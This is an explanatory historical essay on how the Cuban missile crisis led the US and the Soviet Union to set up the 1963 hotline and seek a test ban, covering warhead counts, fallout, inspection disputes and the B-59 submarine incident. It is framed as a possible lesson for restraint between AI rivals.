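# How near-catastrophe led nuclear rivals to accept limits, and whether AI rivals could do the same

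## What were the nuclear rivals racing for, and what would count as restraint?

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build more, and more capable, nuclear weapons. It began in earnest when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and lasted until the Soviet state dissolved in 1991. Twice, the rivals accepted limits soon after a danger to both of them became apparent. In 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct communications link (the hotline) and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. In 1987 and 1991, a few years after scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could chill the planet, they signed treaties requiring them to give up large numbers of weapons. The timing alone doesn't establish how much the danger contributed to these limits. That question also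 bears on the present rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence.

### Warheads, missiles and tests

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, and a bomber or missile carries it to the target. Each government wanted enough warheads, bombers and missiles to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and each saw the other's purchases as a threat to that ability. Explosive power grew first, and by 1953 both sides had hydrogen bombs, roughly 1,000 times more powerful than the fission bombs of 1945 (Vaynman and Williams, 2005). Both sides then deployed missiles alongside their bombers, some in silos on land and some in submarines. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates that more than 80 percent of Soviet intercontinental missiles stood on alert during the Cold War, ready to fire within minutes.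 The United States kept virtually all of its working intercontinental missiles on similar alert.

Military planning pushed the number of weapons up further. Each early bomb could explode at only one strength, so planners who wanted a weapon for every contingency needed many different bombs for each aircraft.

Robert S. Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and Hans M. Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists compiled estimates of both arsenals for every year of the race, which CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reproduces:

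| Warheads | 1962 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27,387 | 24,401 |
| Soviet Union | 3,322 | 45,000 |
| Both | 30,709 | 69,401 |

In 1962 the United States had about eight warheads for every Soviet one. The Soviet Union drew ahead in 1978 and by 1986 had nearly twice as many as the United States. Much of that lead was in short-range weapons. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) estimates that in 1985 the United States had about 12,000 long-range warheads, which could reach the other side's homeland, and the Soviet Union about 10,000. The United States was therefore clearly ahead when the two rivals bargained in 1963, but they were roughly equal when they bargained in 1987.

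The American figures are reliable. The NNSA, which maintains the warheads, has published official totals of 25,540 for 1962 and 23,317 for 1986, a little lower because it leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Soviet figures are much less certain, since Moscow traditionally released almost nothing about its forces. The 45,000 matches a number that Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's minister of atomic energy, gave in 1993, and the estimates jump by nearly 6,000 between 1985 and 1986, which looks more like a change of source than a surge in production. Von Hippel's total for the two countries in 1986 is about 60,000. These differences don't change the general picture, in which the American lead vanished while the combined stockpile roughly doubled.

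The rivals also competed in testing, and testing was the first thing they agreed to limit. Designers in the 1950s could not reliably calculate how a new weapon would behave. A hydrogen bomb uses one nuclear explosion to compress and ignite a second stage, and a small error in the physics can greatly change the result. The designers of the American "Bravo" test of 1954 expected a blast of about 6 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), but it produced 15. Tests also showed whether smaller, lighter warheads would work, which mattered a great deal once missiles had to lift them. Other tests showed what an explosion would do to radars, silos and other warheads.

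That is why military leaders fought for testing. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that the country could achieve or keep superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, quotes this argument and counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In 1962 alone the nuclear powers, by then including France, set off a record 178 explosions above and below ground, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

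### Fallout, and the trouble with checking

A nuclear explosion near the ground vaporises soil and the remains of the bomb and carries both upwards. The radioactive material that comes back down is called fallout. Heavier particles land downwind within hours, while the finest can stay aloft for months or years and settle around the world. Fallout from the Bravo test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. Scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, worried privately about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that had entered the food supply and that the body absorbs as it does calcium. In public, the Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the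 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Fallout was a shared danger, meaning it would harm both rivals whichever was ahead. An American lead in warheads did not protect American children from strontium-90.

A government that gives up nuclear tests wants to know that its rival has given them up too. How hard this was to verify depended on where the test took place. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris across borders, where anyone with the right aircraft and filters can collect it. Kimball and Boese note that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would therefore need no inspectors. An underground explosion may produce nothing but a tremor, which an earthquake can also produce.

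In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to assess how well instruments could detect nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network could still miss smaller underground tests, and some tremors would remain ambiguous. The United States therefore proposed on-site inspections, in which foreign inspectors would examine the site of a suspicious tremor on the other state's territory.

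Moscow regarded inspection as espionage. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that if inspectors had come in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviet Union had roughly 3,000 warheads against America's 27,000, so he had reason to hide its weakness. American officials wanted inspection partly because it would open up Soviet society to outside observers. Better seismometers could therefore narrow the dispute but not end it, because openness would still hurt the weaker and more secretive side more.

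Warheads are harder still to check, because a state can store them out of sight. Negotiators mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers instead. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, note that arms control agreements have traditionally not required states to destroy warheads and have ignored short-range and stored weapons.

### Four kinds of restraint

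Restraint is a limit that a state accepts on its own weapons or technology programme while the competition continues. A government can restrain itself without a treaty, for example by unilaterally stopping testing and waiting to see what its rival does. Arms control is a narrower term for limits that rivals agree on or reciprocate.

The words "while the competition continues" exclude much of the reduction in nuclear arsenals. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world total fell from a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000 now, with the overwhelming majority of the fall in the 1990s. For most of that decade the Soviet Union no longer existed. On Norris and Kristensen's figures, the two rivals' arsenals shrank by about 17,000 warheads, or a quarter, between 1986 and 1991. Only the cuts from those years are much evidence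 of what rivals will do while they are still rivals.

Limits differ in how much a state gives up. The least demanding is a communication link such as the 1963 hotline, which requires a state to accept only that its rival should be able to reach it quickly. This is a borderline case, since it does not restrict weapons or slow any programme.

A ban on one activity requires rivals to give up more. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but left each side free to test underground and to build as many weapons as it liked.

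A ceiling on forces goes further because it stops growth in whatever it covers. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led to an accord in 1972, froze American missiles at 1,710 and Soviet ones at 2,347, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Overtakes U.S. in Nuclear Warhead Deployment*. The talks did not limit warheads, and both sides went on to fit several to a single missile.

The most demanding kind of restraint is a reduction, in which a state gives up weapons it already has. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, about 2,700 of them by von Hippel's count. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads.

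This scale measures how much rivals give up, not how much safer they become. A hotline that prevented one mistaken launch would do more for safety than a treaty that scrapped a thousand surplus warheads.

### Danger lived through and danger read about

A near-catastrophe is an event that almost caused a disaster. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles on the island. A forecast catastrophe is a disaster known only from calculation or modelling. An example is nuclear winter, the predicted cooling and darkening of the Earth by smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war.

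The Cuban missile crisis and nuclear winter are often paired because limits followed both, but leaders experienced them differently. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev lived through the crisis and made its decisions themselves, under pressure and with incomplete information, while Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev could only read or hear about nuclear winter. From a near-catastrophe, leaders learn about the likelihood of disaster, because they see how easily events could slip out of their control. Nuclear winter taught them about the harm a war would do. If the calculations were right, even a country that struck first and suffered no retaliation would go cold and hungry along with its victim. A sceptical official could also dispute a climate model's assumptions, but could not dispute that there had been missiles in Cuba.

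Fallout was a harm already under way, which scientists could measure, so it fits neither description. The 1963 treaty dealt with fallout directly but did nothing about the missiles that had nearly led to war. Anyone who credits the Cuban crisis with the treaty therefore has to show how fear of nuclear war led to a ban on tests that spread fallout.

### Three claims about cause

The most modest claim is that restraint followed the danger, which dates alone can settle. The agreements were signed after the danger, but some of the proposals came before it. Test-ban talks opened in October 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1981, before anyone had published a study of nuclear winter, Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled those it aimed there.

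The claim that the danger contributed to the restraint is stronger, and it needs evidence that leaders or officials had the danger in mind and then accepted something they had earlier refused. Burr and Montford say that the Cuban crisis increased both sides' interest in a test ban. They also describe protest over fallout and Kennedy's fear of a nuclear-armed China, either of which could also have contributed. For the 1980s, von Hippel credits Gorbachev, the Western protest movements and Reagan, and doesn't mention nuclear winter. Nuclear winter may still have had an influence, but someone has to demonstrate it.

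The most ambitious claim is that restraint would not have come without the danger. Nobody can rerun 1963 without the Cuban crisis, so the evidence can only be indirect. Some of it comes from how close the rivals had already come to the same limit before the crisis. By the spring of 1960, negotiators had agreed on the outline of a partial test ban, but not on the number of inspections or the length of a pause in small underground tests. This counts against the claim, though not decisively, since the talks then failed. Close calls that produced no limits can show that danger was not enough by itself, but not whether it was needed.

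### Timeline, 1958–1991

- 31 March 1958: The Soviet Union announces a halt to its nuclear tests and calls on others to follow.
- July–August 1958: Scientists from both sides meet in Geneva to study how to detect tests.
- 31 October 1958: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain open test-ban talks, and a moratorium on testing begins.
- 1 May 1960: Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of an early agreement collapse.
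- 1 September 1961: The Soviet Union resumes testing; the United States follows within weeks.
- October 1962: The Cuban missile crisis.
- 10 June 1963: Kennedy announces new test-ban talks in Moscow.
- 20 June 1963: The United States and the Soviet Union agree to set up the hotline.
- 5 August 1963: The two countries and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty.
- October 1964: China tests its first nuclear weapon.
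- May 1972: The two rivals sign their first accords limiting long-range missiles and missile defences.
- November 1981: Reagan proposes that both sides give up medium-range missiles in Europe.
- 1982: Talks on reducing long-range weapons (START) begin in Geneva.
- March 1983: Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences against missiles.
- September 1983: A Soviet early-warning system gives a false alarm of an American missile attack.
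- December 1983: American scientists publish detailed calculations of nuclear winter.
- 6 August 1985: Gorbachev begins a unilateral halt to Soviet nuclear tests.
- 15 January 1986: Gorbachev proposes to abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000.
- July 1986: An American environmental group sets up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.
- October 1986: Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik and fail to agree on deep cuts.
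- December 1987: Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty.
- July 1991: George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev sign START I.
- September–October 1991: Bush and then Gorbachev announce withdrawals of most short-range nuclear weapons.
- December 1991: The Soviet Union dissolves.

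## How did the Cuban missile crisis lead to the hotline?

The hotline was the first of the 1963 agreements, and its connection to the Cuban missile crisis is unusually direct. In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to avert a war through messages that took hours to arrive. Eight months later their governments agreed to set up a link that could deliver a message in minutes. Both governments had proposed such a link before the crisis, so the idea did not originate there, but the crisis may explain why they finally acted on it.

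### The crisis as the leaders saw it

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government had survived an American-backed invasion the year before. The missiles could reach the American mainland from the island. Kennedy learned of them in mid-October, and on 22 October he announced the discovery and a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop more weapons from arriving. The blockade did not remove the missiles already there. By 27 October, the Soviet missile division in Cuba could fire from all 24 of its launchers, according to a report by its commander, published in English by the National Security Archive (2013), a Washington institute that collects declassified records.

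During the crisis, Kennedy told his brother Robert, the attorney general, that he put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Graham Allison, who reports the remark in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2022), writes that nothing historians have found since makes the odds look better. Kennedy's estimate was an impression that nobody can test against a single event, but it is good evidence of how close to war he thought he was. Allison adds that at such odds, a few such crises would make war almost certain. Even at a one-in-three risk each time, the chance of getting through three crises without war would be about 30 percent.

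Khrushchev sounded just as alarmed. In his letter to Kennedy of 26 October 1962, he wrote that he had taken part in two wars and that, if another broke out, neither leader would have the power to stop it. He compared the crisis to a rope with a knot that would get tighter the harder the two men pulled, until nobody could untie it. He offered to stop shipping weapons to Cuba and said that if the United States promised not to invade, the Soviet military specialists there would have no reason to stay. The letter was also a bargaining move, so he may have exaggerated his alarm, but it included a concession, and he had already backed away from a confrontation at sea.

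Kennedy did not know about that retreat when it happened. On 24 October he read another angry letter from Khrushchev and concluded that the Soviet ships would sail through the blockade. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) notes that Khrushchev had ordered the ships back before he sent the letter, and that they turned round more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line.

The worst day was Saturday 27 October. Khrushchev sent a new message adding the condition that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. That evening Kennedy replied to Khrushchev's more promising letter of 26 October and sent his brother Robert to see Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. *Near Disaster in '62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*, a Los Angeles Times article, quotes Dobrynin's message reporting Robert Kennedy's warning that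 a war could begin in which millions of Americans and Russians would die. Robert Kennedy also offered to remove the missiles from Turkey in four or five months, but said the president could not discuss this in public because NATO had formally decided to station them there.

The next day Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba and bring them home. Publicly, he did so in return for an American promise not to invade. The trade over Turkey stayed secret, and the Americans took care to leave no trace of it. When Khrushchev set out the terms in a confidential letter of 28 October, Robert Kennedy kept it overnight, then asked Dobrynin to take it back because it recorded an exchange. By the Wilson Center's count, only nine American officials knew of the deal. President Kennedy told Harry Truman, the former president, that he had rejected the demand over Turkey,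 according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. When the US Air Force dismantled the missiles in Turkey in April 1963, its leaders did not know why (National Security Archive, 2023).

Khrushchev's letter did not appear in print until 1992. Until then, people outside the small circle who knew of the trade could easily conclude that Khrushchev had backed down only because Kennedy stood firm. Kennedy, who had made the trade, had reason to draw a different lesson.

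### Dangers that came to light decades later

In January 1992, at a conference in Havana, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the Soviet deployment in Cuba, revealed that the force there had also had battlefield nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive counts 98 of these tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. During the crisis, American intelligence had not located any nuclear warheads on the island. Photographs showed a rocket launcher that could carry one, but American planners discounted the possibility. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in 1962, said he had not known about the weapons until the Soviet disclosure.

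The United States had been assembling an invasion force, so it matters a great deal whether Soviet officers in Cuba could have fired these weapons without asking Moscow. They had the physical means. Gribkov said that the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had given them oral permission to fire if the Americans landed. But Malinovsky never signed the written version of that order, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its approval. The National Security Archive takes the prohibition as a sign that the officers had believed they were free to fire, and concludes that they would very probably have done so in the first salvo. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because an invasion would have come after the prohibition, and the officers might have obeyed it.

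The other disclosure concerned B-59, one of four Soviet submarines that had each set out with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American warships tracked B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Its batteries ran down, and it surfaced that night among American ships and aircraft. Planes passed 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and cannon firing. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently thought that war had begun. Several Soviet submariners, in accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022), said that he ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway and delayed him. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the conning tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and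 the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoy published this story in 1995, based on interviews with Vadim Orlov, who had led B-59's radio intercept unit. On 14 October 1997, Arkhipov described the chaos on the tower but avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo. A conference in Havana in October 2002 made the episode widely known. Savitsky probably gave the order, but this is not certain, because the men who described it did not witness the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov, who did, never publicly confirmed the order.

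The Americans didn't know about the battlefield weapons or the torpedo, so these dangers cannot have influenced what Kennedy did in 1963. Even Moscow may not have heard about the B-59 incident, because the submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted for their superiors in December 1962.

Soviet leaders did know about the battlefield nuclear weapons, and the danger led them to show some restraint almost at once. They had first intended to leave the weapons in Cuba and train the Cuban army to use them. Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, spent much of November negotiating with Castro, who ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and told his UN representative that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan concluded that Moscow could not control its ally. He suggested to Moscow that he cite an "unpublished law" against transferring the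 warheads, and on 22 November he told Castro that they had to go. They left on 1 December. The United States had not asked for their removal, because it did not know they were there.

Leaders can learn from close calls, but only from what they find out about them, and the people closest to the danger may have reasons to keep quiet. Leaders may also learn from a danger they have misunderstood, as Kennedy did with the Soviet ships. Kennedy and Khrushchev could both see that slow communication was a problem, but they did not know that a frightened submarine captain might start a nuclear war. A direct link between them would have done nothing to prevent that.

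### A letter that took eleven and a half hours

A messenger delivered Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy translated it and dated its telegram 7 p.m. Moscow time. The White House received the text at 9:15 that evening, Washington time, according to the State Department's note on the copy in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the embassy to the White House, more than nine of them after the time on the telegram. Khrushchev sent a second message, which added a demand about Turkey, before Kennedy had replied to the first.

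On 28 October 1962, Khrushchev and Kennedy were effectively negotiating by radio. Khrushchev broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy explained in his reply the same day that he was responding to the broadcast because the official text had not reached him yet. Broadcasting was quick, but everybody could listen, so it was useless for a secret bargain. Robert Kennedy had tried to speed up the private channel the evening before by giving Dobrynin the number of a direct telephone line to the White House, according to Dobrynin's cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. That helped only at the Washington end, because Dobrynin still had to cable Moscow and wait for an answer.

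Faster messages might have prevented Kennedy's mistake about the ships on 24 October, but only if Khrushchev had wanted to correct it. That day, Khrushchev sent a letter of condemnation and did not mention that he had ordered the ships to turn back.

### An idea older than the crisis

By 1958, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, were urging American officials to create a direct link, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). A direct telephone line also appeared in Peter Bryant's 1958 novel *Red Alert*, the basis for the film *Dr. Strangelove*, according to Electrospaces (2012), a blog about government communications. In 1960 Gorkin put the idea to Khrushchev and to Kennedy, who was then running for president, and both were interested.

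Secretary of State Dean Rusk recommended that Kennedy propose a telephone connection to Khrushchev when they met in Vienna in June 1961, but Kennedy did not raise it. A confrontation over Berlin the next month led the State Department to reconsider the idea, and Khrushchev privately repeated his interest. The United States formally proposed a link between the leaders in April 1962. In June, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that covered such a link. The negotiations then stalled.

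The two governments moved quickly after the crisis. The United States presented a new proposal for a hotline in December 1962, and both sides signed a memorandum of understanding in Geneva on 20 June 1963. In Allison's simpler account, Kennedy proposed the hotline right after the crisis and Khrushchev accepted. That account leaves out four earlier years in which advisers, a magazine editor and both governments had promoted the idea without result.

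Both sides already accepted the idea of a link in principle, but they had no pressing reason to settle it until the crisis made both leaders wait for messages while their forces were on alert. In his confidential letter of 28 October, Khrushchev warned Kennedy that the crisis "may repeat again" and that they could not put off dealing with its causes. On the same day, he publicly offered to resume talks on banning nuclear weapons, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the aftermath.

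This is strong evidence that the danger contributed to the agreement, but much weaker evidence that the agreement would never have come without it. Both governments had already made proposals by June 1962, and a lesser scare or more time might have been enough. A link was also cheap, and it gave a sceptical general much less to oppose than the test ban the two sides were negotiating at the same time.

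### How the link worked

The hotline was a pair of teletype circuits, which sent typed text from a machine in one capital to a printer in the other. Many people imagine it as a red telephone, and Allison also describes it as a telephone. Officials first proposed a telephone but came to think that speech would be dangerous, because a leader might lose his temper or phrase something badly, or an interpreter might mistranslate. A written message gave the recipient time to have it translated properly and to think about the reply.

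Moscow sent its messages in Russian and Washington sent its messages in English, and the receiving side translated them. Because each capital needed machines that could print the other's alphabet, the two governments exchanged four sets of equipment, with a year's supply of spare parts, without payment. The text of the agreement, FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), covers such details at some length but devotes only a few lines to the purpose of the link, which was established "for use in time of emergency".

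The main circuit was a cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. If it failed, operators could switch to a radio circuit through Tangier in Morocco, as Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes. The American equipment was in the Pentagon, with a direct relay to the White House.

The cable crossed several other countries, so the messages had to travel in code. At each end, an encoding machine combined the text with a stream of characters from a keying tape, and the receiving machine could recover the text only with a matching tape. Each government made the tapes for the messages it sent and gave copies to the other side's embassy in its capital, which sent them home. The United States supplied the encoding machines for the Soviet terminal, and the Soviet Union paid for them. Because both sides used the same kind of machine and tapes made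 specially for the link, neither had to reveal the codes that protected its other secret messages.

The link went into service on 30 August 1963. The Americans tested it with "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back", which contains every letter of the English alphabet. The Soviet operators replied in Russian with a description of a sunset, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

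### Twenty messages in June 1967

Almost four years passed before either leader sent a substantive message over the hotline. The Six-Day War began on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, and soon with Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed and supported Egypt and Syria, and it held the United States responsible for restraining Israel. At 7:59 that morning, a hotline message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington. He wanted the fighting to stop and asked President Lyndon Johnson to put pressure on Israel. By 10 June the hotline had carried 20 messages, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange.

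The equipment worked as its designers had intended. According to the archival note on Johnson's first reply (1967), he approved the text at 8:47 a.m. and operators began sending it at 8:57. Moscow had received it by 8:59, an hour after Kosygin's own message reached Washington.

With transmission down to a few minutes, the delays were now inside the two governments. Documents in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that Johnson approved another message at 7:45 on the evening of 6 June, but operators did not transmit it until 8:23. Soviet leaders had apparently settled the content of their 6 June message by three in the morning, but they did not send it for another ten hours. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations, who was trying to negotiate a ceasefire, was waiting for instructions. Simon and Simon conclude that a fast link between leaders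 loses much of its value when their diplomats cannot keep up.

At its best, the link cleared up errors that might have become dangerous. Soviet newspapers had accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack, and American diplomats had complained through ordinary channels with little effect. Johnson denied the accusation over the hotline and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials confirmed this with their own ships in the Mediterranean, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. On 8 June, after an attack on the American naval ship *Liberty*, Johnson used the link to tell Kosygin what had happened before he could hear it from anyone else. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

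Kosygin also used the link to threaten. On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, he wrote that the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military", if they did not stop. He warned of a clash between the superpowers that could end in "a grave catastrophe". Johnson replied without making threats of his own. He assured Kosygin that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not mean to take Damascus, and asked him to use his influence with Syria. The two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

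Johnson later told Kosygin that the link had helped to reduce the tension, but Simon and Simon attribute the peaceful outcome mainly to the calm of American officials. They also observe that the speed of the exchange carried risks. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out over lunch with an American diplomat how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the situation had changed by the time they met. If the messages that morning had turned hostile, Soviet leaders would have had to decide without his report.

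Even so, the comparison with 1962 suggests that the hotline helped. Kosygin could have issued his threat by other means, and without the hotline he might have waited half a day for a reassuring answer while Israeli forces kept moving. Nobody knows whether he would have acted in that time, but Johnson's calm reply could only help if it arrived before Soviet leaders decided what to do.

### What a communications link could not do

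The two governments kept improving the hotline. Under a 1971 agreement they added satellite circuits, keeping the original circuits running until the new ones worked. Under a later agreement, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), they installed fax machines that could send maps and charts as well as text. By 2013, according to the Associated Press, the link also carried email and telephone calls. The calls brought back the risks of haste and mistranslation that the original designers had wanted to avoid.

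The hotline's record is hard to assess. Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which one side or the other used it during the Cold War, but historians have ready access to the messages from only the first, in 1967. The link may have calmed later crises, or leaders may have used it mainly to repeat what their ambassadors were already conveying. The Soviet leadership does not seem to have considered it special in 1967. When Johnson suggested to Kosygin that they hold a summit every year, Kosygin declined, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

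The memorandum did not limit any weapons. It required each government to keep the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require the leaders to send or answer messages. From 12 May to 4 June 1967, as Egypt sent troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, Johnson and Kosygin exchanged letters through their embassies, although the hotline was working. Neither used it until the war had begun.

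## Why was a test ban signed in 1963 after five years of failure?

The test ban took much longer to agree than the hotline because generals and weapon designers on both sides badly wanted to keep testing. Negotiators from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began work in Geneva in October 1958 and still had no treaty in early July 1963, but later that month they finished one in Moscow in ten days. It closely followed an American draft that the Soviet government had rejected in August 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis. The question is why Khrushchev accepted those terms a year later.

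### A pause without a treaty

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop nuclear testing, having just completed a large series of tests. Documents collected by Burr and Montford show that the American government was divided over how to respond. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to continue testing. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that the United States would lose allies if it did. President Dwight Eisenhower had complained as early as 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe gave him a strategic reason to stop, as it found that the United States would soon lead in nearly every class of weapon and that a ban would help preserve the lead.

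In August 1958, the day after scientists in Geneva finished their report on detecting nuclear tests, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. All three countries rushed through a last round of tests that autumn and then stopped. The pause lasted almost three years without a signed agreement or inspectors.

The talks to make the test moratorium permanent soon ran into trouble over underground tests, partly because of a mistake. Air Force analysts studied the tremors from the last American explosions and concluded that small tests would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. They also greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Soviet negotiators challenged the figures, and even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but the work was so secret that several years passed before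 anyone found the error. In January 1959 American diplomats presented the new data in Geneva. Dulles expected Moscow to see it as a breach of faith, and the Soviet delegation dismissed it as a diversion.

Opponents of a ban also developed theories about how to cheat. The best known came from Albert Latter of RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. He proposed that a country could explode a bomb in a huge cavity, where the blast would expand into empty space and hit the surrounding rock with much less force. Robert Bacher, a physicist who reviewed the idea for the government, reported that hiding a 10-kiloton test would require a hole of about a million cubic metres, costing $2 million to $4 million. He doubted that anyone would do it but could not fault the physics. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president that a 100-kiloton test might look like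 a half-kiloton one. To cover every tremor of that size, inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 sites a year, though the earthquake error inflated that number. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

The obvious response was to leave underground tests out of the ban, and Eisenhower had already offered to ban atmospheric tests alone in April 1959. Khrushchev rejected this and insisted on a complete ban, although he suggested that the two sides might agree on a fixed number of inspections a year. They came close to a compromise in the spring of 1960, but the U-2 affair then caused the collapse of the summit where their leaders were to settle it.

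The pause ended during the confrontation over Berlin in 1961. In early August Kennedy told his advisers that the United States should resume testing "fairly soon", but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. Khrushchev, who was under pressure from his own military, resumed testing first, on 1 September. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric test ban that each country would monitor with its own instruments. Khrushchev refused that too, and on 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as the American Bravo test. Kennedy had resumed underground testing in September 1961 and followed with atmospheric testing in April 1962. The two countries set off more than 200 explosions in 1961 and 1962.

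### How many inspections?

American officials planned to deter cheating by inspecting a sample of suspicious tremors. In 1960 they arrived at 20 visits a year by taking a fifth of the tremors above a certain size that they expected to be unable to identify, which implies about 100 such tremors. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site, a government that hid five tests among 100 tremors would face roughly a two-in-three chance that 20 visits would include at least one of them. With three visits, the chance would fall to about one in seven. In practice intelligence officers could steer inspectors towards places where they had noticed digging, which would raise both chances. There was a technical case for more visits, but nobody could calculate how large a risk of exposure was enough to deter Moscow.

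The table shows how many annual inspections on Soviet territory each side proposed. The figures come from Burr and Montford and from a formerly secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), which handled the negotiations.

| | American and British proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12–20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | None |
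| January 1963 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

The Western figure fell partly because the science improved. In the summer of 1962 Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting tests, found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than Washington had claimed. Soviet officials took this as proof that inspectors and foreign monitoring stations were unnecessary. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, seemed to concede part of the point. According to the Office of the Historian, he reportedly told journalists at Geneva airport on 14 July that stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary. Washington corrected him the same day.

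James Goodby, an American official who worked on the talks, had concluded early in 1962 that a complete ban was probably out of reach. In interviews published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, he describes spending that summer with a junior colleague, Thomas Pickering, drafting a second treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. He took it through five drafts with the British before showing it to the Pentagon. On 27 August the American and British governments presented both treaties in Geneva and told the Soviet delegation it could accept either.

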